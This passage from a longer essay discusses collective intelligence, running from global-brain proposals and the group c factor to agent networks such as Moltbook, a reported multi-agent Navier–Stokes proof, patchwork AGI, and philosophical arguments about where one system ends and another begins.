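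His proposal also gives a lot of power to whoever or whatever runs the theater. He compares it with a planned community of copies of Novamente, an AI system he was developing. The copies would communicate through a server that had its own mind and goals and defined their shared vocabulary. Because the copies would come to think in that vocabulary, the server would influence their thoughts without giving them orders. A global brain would guide people similarly. Nobody would have to obey it, but anyone who wanted to use the same databases, mailing lists and vocabulary as everyone else would have to use what it produced.

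Goertzel says that people are too complex to serve as neurons, and that belonging to a mindplex need not be more restrictive than belonging to a social group. How restrictive it is depends on how easy it is to leave. A person can quit a chess club and join another, but someone who could avoid the global brain only by losing touch with everybody else would have little choice. Such a mindplex would also differ from Heylighen's global brain, which no machine controls.

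### Schneider's argument for a global brain without AGI

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that a global brain can form without human-like AGI, and that many people are becoming part of one. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until at least one "hyperintelligent" system exists, which may be either a savant or a superintelligence.
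2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain. It has an integrated presence across the internet and includes, or cooperates with, leading apps and search engines.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" in a global brain, meaning that they send it information and get feedback from it.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

She concludes that people who connect to the network in this way become part of a global brain.

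Schneider thinks hyperintelligence has already arrived, in the form of savants. She uses a weak sense of general intelligence, in which a creature or machine must combine information from different senses and subjects, and respond flexibly to its goals and to new situations. Dogs and octopuses meet this standard, and she argues that chatbots that can handle text, images and speech on almost any topic do too. The standard is much easier to meet than AGI, since a dog would fail every test of AGI.

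She calls a system "strict AGI" if its mental abilities, or at least its behaviour, are indistinguishable from a normal person's. Language models fall short of people in some ways, such as making up facts and telling users what they want to hear, but are far ahead in others, such as writing a ten-page paper in seconds. She calls them savants because of this unevenness, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues call a jagged profile. She expects that they would never be strict AGI even without their faults, because no developer would remove a superhuman skill just to satisfy a definition. She concludes that AI could become superintelligent without ever becoming AGI.

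That conclusion depends on the word "strict". Under the definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and from OpenAI, a machine can exceed people and still count as AGI, so writing too fast would not disqualify it. Schneider defines superintelligence as being better than people in every way, and any such system would also be AGI by these ordinary definitions. Her more important point, that a global brain could appear before AGI, still holds because a savant with serious weaknesses might be capable enough to run a global network.

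### People as nodes

Schneider distinguishes nodes that only send information, such as a camera filming a beach, from dynamical nodes, which also receive feedback. A phone can make someone a dynamical node, as a brain implant could. Social media platforms collect data about what holds people's attention and use it to choose what to show them next, which changes what they do. Schneider thinks that platforms often favour emotional and negative material because it keeps people online, and that this strengthens users' existing beliefs. This is an unpleasant version of links strengthening with use, in which links strengthen when they benefit the platform.

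She says the premise about people becoming nodes is already true. Strictly, it can't be true yet unless the premise about the global brain is too, because nobody can be a node in something that doesn't exist. She has shown only that people are in feedback loops with large AI services, and they would become nodes in a global brain if those services grew into one. She seems to accept this reading when she says people may already be nodes in an "incipient" system.

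The last premise is also open to question. A shopper who buys oat milk affects what a supermarket stocks, and what it stocks affects what the shopper buys next. This is a feedback loop, but few people would call the shopper part of the supermarket. Schneider's broad definition of a node includes anything that supplies information or carries out a step in the system's processing. A critic could accept that people are nodes in this sense but deny that they are part of a brain in any interesting sense.

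Schneider's argument doesn't require that a phone or the internet be part of the user's mind. Some philosophers think a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, while others think it isn't connected closely enough to the brain. Schneider doesn't take a side on whether laptops can be, though she thinks a well-integrated brain implant would be part of the mind. Either way, a person could be part of a global brain, just as a clerk can be part of a government without the government being part of the clerk's mind.

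### Testing the definition on Wikipedia, a stock market and Google

Schneider defines a global brain as a hyperintelligent artificial system that meets five conditions:

1. It is a complex adaptive system, which means that it has many connected parts that adapt and organise themselves, without complete central control, and can produce unexpected results. Economies and flocks of birds are examples.
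2. It draws on a significant amount of internet content.
3. It has many of the human brain's abilities, such as attention, memory, prediction and face recognition.
4. It includes nodes, such as data centres, cameras and human users.
5. It sets and pursues goals of its own, or an organisation controls it.

She calls a global brain "autonomous" if it pursues its own goals and "leashed in" if it only does what an organisation wants. Three familiar systems compare like this:

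| Condition | Wikipedia | A stock market | Google's linked services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex adaptive system | yes | yes | probably |
| Draws on internet content | yes, through its editors | only through its traders | yes |
| Many of the brain's abilities | mainly memory | mainly prediction | yes |
| Includes nodes | yes | yes | yes |
| Has its own goals or a controller | doubtful | doubtful | yes, a controller |

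Wikipedia organises itself well. Heylighen points out that each edit leaves something for other people to correct or extend, so millions of volunteers can coordinate without a plan. A foundation runs the website, but volunteers decide what nearly all the articles say. A stock market combines the predictions of many traders into a price. The exchange sets the rules but doesn't choose the price. The market has no goals in any obvious sense, although every trader does. Neither system is a hyperintelligent AI, though many traders and some editors use AI.

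Both systems would come closer to meeting the condition on abilities if the abilities of their human nodes counted. Traders can recognise faces, remember birthdays and plan holidays, so a stock market would then have nearly all the abilities of a human brain. But any large group of people with an internet connection would also meet the condition, which would make the condition pointless. A better version would count an ability only if the system as a whole uses it, as a stock market uses its traders' predictions but not their memories of birthdays.

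Google's linked services, including search, email, maps, documents and translation, fit the conditions best. In a paper finished in January 2025, Schneider credits Google with about 92% of all search-engine activity. The services share data and AI models, respond to one another and to their users, and serve the aims of one company, Alphabet. They are also hard to avoid. If a colleague sends you a Google document to edit, you will probably have to use it. Self-organisation is the most doubtful condition, because Alphabet plans how its services fit together. But Schneider allows a complex adaptive system to have central hubs, and nobody plans what billions of users will do.

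If Google's services nearly qualify, it's odd that Schneider won't say whether a global brain exists. She expects one within five to ten years, or by about 2035, if it isn't here already. She is cautious partly because governments may run secret systems whose abilities outsiders can't assess. That is a reason not to rule out a hidden global brain, but it doesn't help determine whether a public one exists. The harder issue is how closely the parts must work together. Schneider describes today's internet as a collection of fairly unintegrated programs. She mentions that existing measures of complexity could be used to study integration, but she doesn't apply one or say how much integration would be enough.

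The system's boundaries are also hard to identify. One app may belong to several networks that each use its data differently, and some of the organisations involved may be hidden. Schneider calls this the network identification problem. It also makes control harder, because a company can correct its own chatbot but has no authority over what happens when that chatbot interacts with competitors' systems. She compares managing such a network one product at a time to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves.

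Schneider's global brain also differs from Heylighen's. Hers can belong to a single company, and several could exist at once, while his includes everybody and has no owner. His therefore exists almost by definition, and the open question is how intelligent it is. Neither says what result would show that a network had become intelligent as a whole, so people looking at Google in 2035 could disagree about whether Schneider's forecast had come true.

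## Measuring the general intelligence of groups

Nobody can compare the global brain with a second one, but psychologists have tested hundreds of small groups of people, and AI researchers have begun to test large networks of agents. They don't all mean the same thing by an intelligent group. Some look for one or more of these:

- a common factor: groups that do well at one task tend to do well at others
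- a gain: the group does better than its best member would alone
- breadth: the group can handle tasks from many domains

*Collective intelligence in teams* treats work on the common factor and work on gains, or "synergy", as separate streams of research.

A group can easily meet one criterion and fail another. Suppose 50 teams of three people solve several kinds of puzzle, and the teams that are best at crosswords are also best at sudoku, so their scores share a common factor. If the strongest member of each team would have scored higher alone, no team shows a gain. The puzzles also don't test whether any of the teams could run a shop. By contrast, two airline pilots can handle an engine fire better than either could alone, because one flies while the other works through the checklist, but the pair may be no better than one pilot at anything else.

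Gains are also harder to define than they look. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor take an exam in both subjects, and as a pair they give each question to whoever knows more about it:

| | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| Doctor | 20 | 90 | 55 |
| Pair | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Together, the lawyer and the doctor score 35 points higher on average than either does alone, but no higher than the lawyer at law or the doctor at medicine. Passing questions to the right person gives the pair more breadth than either member has, but doesn't let it answer any question that both would have got wrong.

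### The c factor

Most research on the common factor follows *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010). Woolley and colleagues gave groups a battery of tasks, much as psychologists give people an IQ test, and looked for c, their name for a group counterpart of the g factor. Across two studies, they tested 699 people in groups of two to five.

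In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and planning a shopping trip. All ten correlations between the five main tasks were positive, but they averaged 0.28, well below the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of mental tests in individuals. The first factor captured 43% of the variance and the next only 18%. The first factor's share was 31% in a stricter calculation that leaves out the variance specific to each task.

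Each group then played checkers against a computer. The c score correlated with the result at 0.52, while the members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18. Scores on the group typing task alone correlated with the checkers result at 0.44, perhaps because both tasks reward people who coordinate well at a computer.

The pattern was almost the same in the second study, of 152 groups, where the first factor explained 44% of the variance and the next explained 20%. This time the final task was to design buildings under strict rules. Among 63 people who did it alone, intelligence had a correlation of 0.33 with performance. Among groups, the members' average intelligence did not significantly predict success, but c did.

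Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c, though many managers would expect them to. These features of a group did:

| Feature | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
| Unequal number of speaking turns | −0.41 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Highest intelligence of any member | 0.19 |
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |

Woolley and colleagues measured social sensitivity with a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes. Women scored higher on it than men, which explained most of the link between c and the proportion of women. The figure for speaking turns comes from a smaller set of groups, whose members wore badges that recorded who was talking. Equal turn-taking might also be a result of a group's ability rather than a cause of it, since people may share the talking more equally when everyone has understood the task and has something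 to say.

### Clever members or good teamwork

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta think a group's intelligence depends mostly on the intelligence of its members. They ran three studies with 312 people. According to their abstract, reproduced in *Want a smart team?* (2017), individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group IQ. In a statistical model that combined two of the studies, it accounted for all of the common factor in group IQ. Groups with more women or more equal turn-taking did no better.

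The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reports that Bates and Gupta's groups did tasks close to those in an ordinary IQ test, such as filling in missing letters. When three people sit an IQ test together, we would expect their individual IQs to predict the result. Teamwork can matter more in brainstorming and moral judgments.

Random assignment also limits what either side can show about real organisations. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15, the average IQs of randomly formed groups of three have a standard deviation of only 8.7. A company that hires only top graduates and one that hires anybody will differ much more in average IQ, and IQ might explain more of the difference in their performance.

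A separate criticism is that the common factor is weak. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six published samples and found that it explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. They also suspected that two statistical artefacts had inflated it. One is lack of effort. If five of 40 groups are bored and rush, they will do badly on every task, and the tasks will correlate even if the other 35 groups' scores show no pattern. The other is clustering in the data. For example, if the groups in one cluster had clearer instructions for every task, this can also create correlations.

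Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) reply in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data don't support the artefact explanation and that Crede and Howardson misread the evidence on the factor's strength. Even if boredom did contribute, c might still be useful for prediction, because a team that makes little effort on one occasion may well make little effort on the next. But c would then partly measure willingness instead of ability.

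Rowe and colleagues reviewed 19 samples with a total of 1,359 groups. Every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the c factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. These failures are weaker evidence against a common factor than they seem, because they include Bates and Gupta's studies, in which every correlation between tasks was positive but IQ seemed to be the cause. Across the 12 samples with suitable data, 163 of 171 correlations were positive. There is therefore fairly good evidence that some groups are better than others at many tasks, and the main dispute is over whether this reflects anything beyond the members' own abilities.

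The share of variance captured by the first component is poor evidence of a general factor when a battery is short. The first component of $n$ tests always captures at least $1/n$ of the variance, so with three tasks it captures at least 33%, even if the tasks have nothing in common. Woolley and colleagues take 30 to 50% as the normal range for intelligence tests, so a three-task battery can't fall below that range. Barlow and Dennis used three tasks, plus a more complex one as a check. Their first component captured 42% of the variance although only half of the correlations were positive, and they rejected the c factor.

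Rowe and colleagues also found that c predicted performance on tasks outside the battery, with an average correlation of 0.26, or about 7% of the variance. Nearly all the data came from Woolley and her co-authors. The correlation for members' average IQ was lower, at 0.06, but this figure comes from only five samples. Three earlier meta-analyses, which cover many more kinds of group, found a correlation of 0.28 between average IQ and group performance. It is therefore too early to conclude that employers should test teams instead of applicants.

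The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, c. How well members worked together was the best predictor of c, followed by their individual skill and the make-up of the group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) describes the collaboration measures as about twice as important as skill. The analysis gives skill a larger role than the 2010 paper did, but it is not an independent replication, since two of its five authors also worked on that paper. The finding about collaboration could also be circular if researchers judge how well a group collaborates from the same tasks that determine its c score.

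The c factor may also have its own structure. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a dataset of the same size and found that collective memory, attention and reasoning formed separate factors within a hierarchy, somewhat like the layers of CHC theory. The model fitted best in established groups, whose members had had time to learn who knew what.

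This evidence doesn't show that c covers the full range of group work. *High-performing teams* cites a review by Graf-Drasch and colleagues that found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical reasoning. Tasks that involved planning, creativity or conflicting interests needed several factors. Governments and companies spend much of their time on such tasks, so a group that excels at puzzles might be a bad choice to run a ministry.

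### A score that doesn't need rival groups

A c score ranks groups against one another. A single network has no c factor, just as a single person has no g factor, because both factors are calculated from differences across many groups or people. A high c score doesn't establish that a group gains from working together, although the two may be related. Rowe and colleagues list a study of 59 groups of business students in which c correlated at 0.29 with how fast groups improved beyond their members' own progress.

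The anytime intelligence test scores an agent by the rewards it collects. An examiner could use it to measure directly what a group gains from working together, by comparing the group's score with the scores of its members working alone. Nader Chmait and colleagues have tried this with simulated groups of simple agents and found that communication could help a great deal when each agent saw little of its surroundings. Rowe and colleagues left this work out of their review because it did not involve people.

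A small example shows how such a gain can arise. One of nine cells contains a reward of 1 per step, and an agent can visit any cell at each of ten steps. An agent searching alone finds the right cell on its fifth visit, on average, and then stays there, so it collects 6 of the possible 10 points, a score of 0.6. Three agents that search independently also average 0.6. If they divide up the cells and the one that finds the reward tells the others where it is, the search takes two steps on average. The finder then collects 9 points and the other two collect 8 each, for an average score of 0.83.

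The agents do better in the second case because they divide the work and share what they find, not because each agent is more intelligent. If only one agent could use the reward, the signal would be useless to the others, and a selfish agent that found the reward would not signal.

This approach measures groups, people and machines on a common scale, but the test's environments are too small to involve much negotiation, specialised knowledge or long projects, which are the main reasons people form organisations.

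### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, with over two million members that write posts and comment on one another's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used it to find out whether a very large number of agents becomes collectively intelligent without anyone organising them. They define collective intelligence as a gain:

$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_{i} f_i(x)$$

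Here $f_i(x)$ is the answer that agent $i$ gives to problem $x$ on its own, $\mathcal{I}$ is the way the agents interact, and $g$ is the whole group's answer. The group has to perform better than its best member.

Taken literally, this standard is almost impossible for a large group to meet on questions with one right answer. Suppose each agent has a 7% chance of answering a hard question correctly. If 50 agents try independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one is right, and the group can then only match that agent. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but among two million agents at least one will often be right by luck. A fairer comparison is with the member that does best on average. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison between Moltbook and two of the strongest models its agents commonly used, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet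 4.6.

The researchers disguised their own agents as ordinary members and had them post problems in three tiers. The top tier, joint reasoning, used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions in many subjects. The middle tier, information synthesis, used school arithmetic problems whose facts were spread over several comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, while separate comments gave the number of games per year and the points per game. In the bottom tier, basic interaction, agents only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one in the sequence.

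| Tier | Posts | Posts that got no reply | Good replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 98.4% | 4 of 111 contained correct reasoning |
| Information synthesis | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 were correct |
| Basic interaction | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 continued the sequence |

Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of the exam questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. On Moltbook, at least one comment was correct for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer for 0.14%. Most of this gap arose because most questions received no comments. Among the 35 that did, at least one comment was correct for 11.4% and the discussion reached the right answer for 8.6%, while GPT-5.2 scored 14.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20.0%.

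Those 35 questions are too few to support fine distinctions. The difference between 11.4% and 8.6% is one question, and so is GPT-5.2's lead over the best comments. Li and colleagues also tested whether the discussions helped nine models, after removing comments that contained an explicit answer. Three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve from 8.6% to 14.3%, but it had already scored 14.3% on the same questions without help in the earlier comparison, so its apparent gain is no larger than the difference between its two unaided attempts.

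A much clearer result is that agents seldom tried to combine facts from different comments. When they did attempt the arithmetic, 11 of 12 got it right, so they were able to combine the facts. Conversations across the rest of the platform were also shallow. Popular posts attracted more agents, but most left only one reply.

Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, and Moltbook is a good counterexample to the claim that it always does. But the test may not measure what the agents could do together, because nobody had asked them to solve exam questions and they had no reason to care about the answers. People on an ordinary social network would probably also ignore most of 2,158 exam questions from strangers. Posting the same questions on a network for people would show how much of the result is specific to AI agents.

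### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, a much smaller but organised network of agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The problem was whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid's speed to become infinite in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found that the equations do allow this.

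noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* gives some details of the organisation, taken from OpenAI's own account. The agents worked in groups and could exchange messages within their group, read a stored copy of the internet and run code. They tried different approaches and shared intermediate findings, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to bring promising ideas together, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours*. After those 88 hours, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 putting the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

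The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. That is about 270 messages per agent, or three an hour. In the Moltbook experiment, by contrast, most posts never received a reply. The agents' solution shows that thousands of them can work on the same problem for days without losing track of it, and that the lack of replies on Moltbook was not an inevitable result of its size.

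The proof doesn't show how much the organisation contributed. OpenAI's agents ran on a stronger model than those on Moltbook and had a definite goal. They also used computing power that the company told reporters was worth "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did as much work as a single agent would do in about a hundred years, and perhaps one agent would also have found the proof in that time.

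Many separate attempts could also have been enough to find the proof. If each agent had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding it alone, 10,000 agents that never communicated would have about an 86% chance of at least one success. Testing whether teamwork helped would require running the same model with the same total computing power but no messages between agents. Credit is also disputed, which matters because ideas from outside the network would not be a gain from its teamwork.

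Li and colleagues' definition would not count this success anyway, because it excludes groups with a predefined hierarchy or protocol. The exclusion suits their question, which was whether collective intelligence appears spontaneously. It would be odd in a general measure, because it would also rule out most companies, hospitals and research laboratories.

The result is also weak evidence of breadth. Searching for a proof suits a large group unusually well because a computer can check the answer. Thousands of bad ideas do little harm as long as one agent has a good one and the checker accepts it. A group designing a hospital has no such checker, and one bad idea that gets into the plans can spoil the building. The model behind the agents may well be able to do many other things, but one proof doesn't show that organising 10,000 copies would make it better at them.

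### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Copies of one model have much the same strengths and weaknesses. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on networks of agents with different skills. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in such a network while each agent still falls short of AGI. An agent that couldn't do a task would pass it to a more capable agent, divide it up or buy the missing skill. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents rather than a single machine.

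The idea draws heavily on Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model. Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many AI services, each limited to certain tasks, than from one all-purpose agent. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also analyze what this would mean for safety. They worry especially about a patchwork AGI that nobody planned, because developers who test one agent at a time might not notice it.

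Their example is a report on a company's finances. Agent A takes the job and coordinates the others:

1. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a report.

The group produced a report that none of the four agents could have produced alone, but this gain depends on how the tools were distributed. If Agent A could search, read documents and run code, it might write the whole report itself, as many current agents can. Giving an accountant's calculator to a colleague would create a similar "collective" ability. The demonstration would be convincing if every agent had all the tools and the group still did better than any agent alone.

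The stronger argument for the hypothesis is economic. A law firm with 10,000 emails to sort won't pay a dollar per email for a leading model if a small specialised model can do it well enough for a cent. Such demand could support many cheap specialised models, which would give someone a reason to build software that sends each task to the right one. Tomašev and colleagues consider shared communication standards, such as the Agent2Agent protocol, an important step. They expect the network to stay sparse if fitting agents into real work remains expensive.

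But the same argument can favour a single system. Every handover takes time, and a specialist may misunderstand what the rest of the job needs. Tomašev and colleagues put the time horizon of most models on software tasks below three hours, and later models have gone well beyond that. If single agents keep improving like this, one of them might reach AGI before a patchwork does, even if businesses still use cheaper specialists for routine work.

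Two of the advantages that Tomašev and colleagues expect also conflict to some extent. They note that agents built from the same model may cooperate more easily than people because their aims conflict less. But a patchwork needs members with different skills, and agents from one model are likely to share its weaknesses. Different tools and instructions can make them specialise, but may not help with something the underlying model does badly, such as judging whether a melody sounds right.

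People could fill some of the gaps. For example, a network of agents might plan a building and hire a surveyor to inspect the site. Tomašev and colleagues accept that human help can make the idea trivial, since agents with enough help could do anything people can. They would still count the network as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals and coordinated the work, and people did only narrow or physical tasks.

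### Signs that a patchwork AGI has emerged

A company can test a new model before releasing it, but a patchwork AGI might have no release date. Tomašev and colleagues would recognise one by a combination of gain and breadth: the network would routinely solve problems that none of its agents could solve alone, in enough domains to count as generally intelligent. They suggest monitoring several signs:

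- how complex a task the most capable teams of agents can complete
- how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability
- whether stable, closely connected clusters of agents form within the network

Researchers can already measure what a group gains by working together if they control the whole group. They would give a set of tasks to the group, then to each member alone with the same tools and the same total budget. The Remote Labor Index comes close to such a test, because each agent's score is already the score of a small team, made up of the agent and a critic. Researchers could measure how much the team adds by running the same projects without the critic and letting the main agent spend the money saved.

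Breadth is harder to measure, because most tests examine one domain at a time. The lawyer and the doctor can pass such tests by each answering the questions in their own field. But a medical negligence claim requires someone to connect what the surgeon did with what the law required, which neither could do alone. A good test of patchwork AGI would need many such tasks, covering many combinations of domains. Li and colleagues' basketball problem has the right form, since its facts are spread over several comments, but any one agent that reads them all can do the arithmetic.

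Task complexity can be measured for software, where METR's time horizons could apply to teams as well as single agents, but it is hard to compare across different kinds of work. The Navier–Stokes proof would be near the top of any scale for mathematics, but its position there would not help compare the team behind it with one that produces films.

New kinds of ability are the hardest sign to measure, because nobody has a rule for counting them. Producing the financial report could count as one new ability or as four old ones used in sequence. An observer who counted every new combination would find thousands of new abilities a day on a busy network, most of them trivial.

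Clusters are the easiest to find if one has the records. Li and colleagues measured something similar on Moltbook, where conversations on even the most popular posts were only about one and a half replies deep on average, so there was little sign of lasting collaboration. Across the wider internet, the records belong to many companies, and no outsider can see them all. A tight cluster is also weak evidence of intelligence, since a thousand spam bots promoting the same cryptocurrency would form one. Clusters may be most useful for showing examiners which agents to test together.

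## Where one system ends and another begins

Anyone who tests a group of agents together assumes that the group is one system. So does anyone who scores a model with its tools or claims that a company is cleverer than its staff. Philosophers argued about such cases long before anyone built an AI agent, though they mostly asked whether the whole system understands or feels anything.

### The Chinese room

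In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) responded to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of his examples, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this. Some AI researchers held that a program like this literally understood the story.

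Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a Chinese story, some questions about it, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. Following the rules, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any of the Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this conclusion from a broader one, that human minds are not computer-like systems.

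The "systems reply" is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His opponents can say that he would then contain two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that the only reason to credit the Chinese one with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that a stomach also processes inputs into outputs, so the systems reply would imply that stomachs understand things too.

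Even if the man in Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that nothing in him does. A person's immune system can recognise a virus that the person has never heard of. But Searle is right that his opponents need some evidence of understanding besides the man's answers.

If intelligence means performance, the systems reply is correct and almost trivial. Searle and the rules can answer questions in Chinese only together, so the score belongs to both. This definition doesn't make stomachs intelligent, since they can't answer questions. Under definitions based on learning, such as Chollet's and Wang's, the verdict depends more on what the rules contain. A room whose rules never change would fail on next year's slang, while one with rules for revising its rules might learn it.

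### A nation that imitates one mind

*The China Brain* (Block, 1978) argues against functionalism, the theory that a mental state such as pain is whatever plays a certain role between a creature's inputs, its other states and its behaviour. Block imagines that the government of China persuades a billion people to imitate one human mind for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio and a simple rule about when to send which signal. Satellites display the system's current state to everyone, and the signals control an artificial body. If functionalism is true, this nation feels pain when the body stubs its toe. Block finds that absurd. He doubts that the system has any mental states, especially feelings.

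A lump of grey matter doesn't look as if it could have feelings either. Block replies that people know brains can have feelings because they have both, whereas the best explanation of the nation's screams is that somebody designed it to imitate screaming. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that an adequate imitation would need at least $10^{30,000,000}$ people, so many that intuitions about them may be worth little. The number is large partly because Block's people stand for entries in a table of the mind's possible states. With one person per neuron, about 100 billion would be enough.

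Whatever it feels, the nation would be as intelligent as the person it imitates, for as long as the imitation worked. Its members' intelligence would hardly matter. A billion chess grandmasters imitating a beginner would play like a beginner. By the standard Li and colleagues applied to Moltbook, this group has no collective intelligence, because it does worse than its best member. It still acts as one system, so a group can count as one intelligent system even if it gains nothing from being a group.

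### When a group has beliefs and goals of its own

Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed a way to tell when an organised group is an agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that any agent must meet, whether it is a person, an animal, a robot or a company:

- It has states that represent how things are (its "beliefs").
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be (its "goals").
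- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals, in line with its beliefs.

Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three.

It may seem that a company's beliefs can only be those of its staff. But suppose three directors agree that their company should launch a product only if it works, they can afford it and it will sell:

| | Works | Affordable | Will sell | Launch |
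|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Director B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Director C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the board decides every question by majority, it accepts all the reasons for launching and then unanimously refuses to launch. To be consistent, it needs a procedure that can overrule its members. It might vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows, in which case the company launches a product that every director opposes. List cites formal results showing that the problem is general. A rational group can't always settle each question using only its members' views on that question. The members still determine what the group believes, but less directly.

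A firm meets the conditions fairly easily. Its accounts and forecasts represent how things are, its targets represent its goals, and it can sign contracts and build factories. List thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit economists' model of a rational agent better than any human does. He argues that if the best explanations of a firm's behaviour have to treat it as an agent, we have provisional reason to believe it is one. The pedestrians on a street, as a group, fail this test, and so do workers on strike, who act together but whose behaviour can be explained person by person.

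A market is a harder case because its prices reflect what traders know, which is something like having beliefs, but it doesn't prefer one price to another. It therefore isn't an agent under List's conditions, although it can find a price that no trader could have worked out. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, so an examiner applying their definition to a market would first have to give it a goal, for example by scoring a betting market on how well it predicts elections.

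The 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem had a common goal and shared their findings, so there is a decent case that they formed one agent for 88 hours, whereas the two million on Moltbook had no common goal. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) distinguishes centralised teams, in which one agent plans for the rest, from decentralised and hybrid ones. A central planner makes the team's goal easy to identify, but one could then say that the planner is the agent and the others are its tools.

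Genewein and colleagues consider fully automated corporations and market-like economies of agents. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. A patchwork AGI in the form of a market might have general intelligence without being an agent.

List suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware" instead of electronics. To help draw the boundaries, he notes that employees make up a company, whereas the people who design an AI system usually only cause it to behave as it does. By this test, the engineers who built Deep Blue were not part of it, but those who adjusted it between games against Kasparov are a borderline case. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2016) uses integrated information theory to examine the separate question of consciousness in groups.

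### Measuring how far a group acts as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, put a number on this. They count a group as one agent to the extent that treating it as a single agent with goals predicts what it will do, even after someone changes its members' situation. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much pollution to allow. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted each country's response as if the country were one agent. They compared the error with that of a forecast that ignored the change:

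| Voting rule | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves: voters pay for the harm their votes do to others | 95.0% |
| Median: the middle preference wins | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: a citizen picked by lot decides | −9.3% |

The last result probably arises because a randomly chosen dictator may have perfectly clear goals, but the next one will have different goals. Whether the same kinds of citizens form something like an agent therefore depends on the voting rule, so organisation matters as well as membership. However, these are simple citizens in an invented world, and being an agent doesn't imply general intelligence, since a country could be perfectly predictable as an agent even if all it could do was choose a pollution level.

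Jørgensen and colleagues also show why the goals have to predict something. We can describe anything as an agent by supposing it is indifferent to every outcome, because whatever it does then counts as rational.

### Copies and conversations

Even a single model has no obvious boundary. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists three candidates for the subject in a language model: the model in general, a chip running it, and the model as it takes part in one conversation, whichever chips are involved. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a list of six candidates, including a character and a whole lineage of models. On one view it discusses, switching to another model partway through a conversation ends the original subject.

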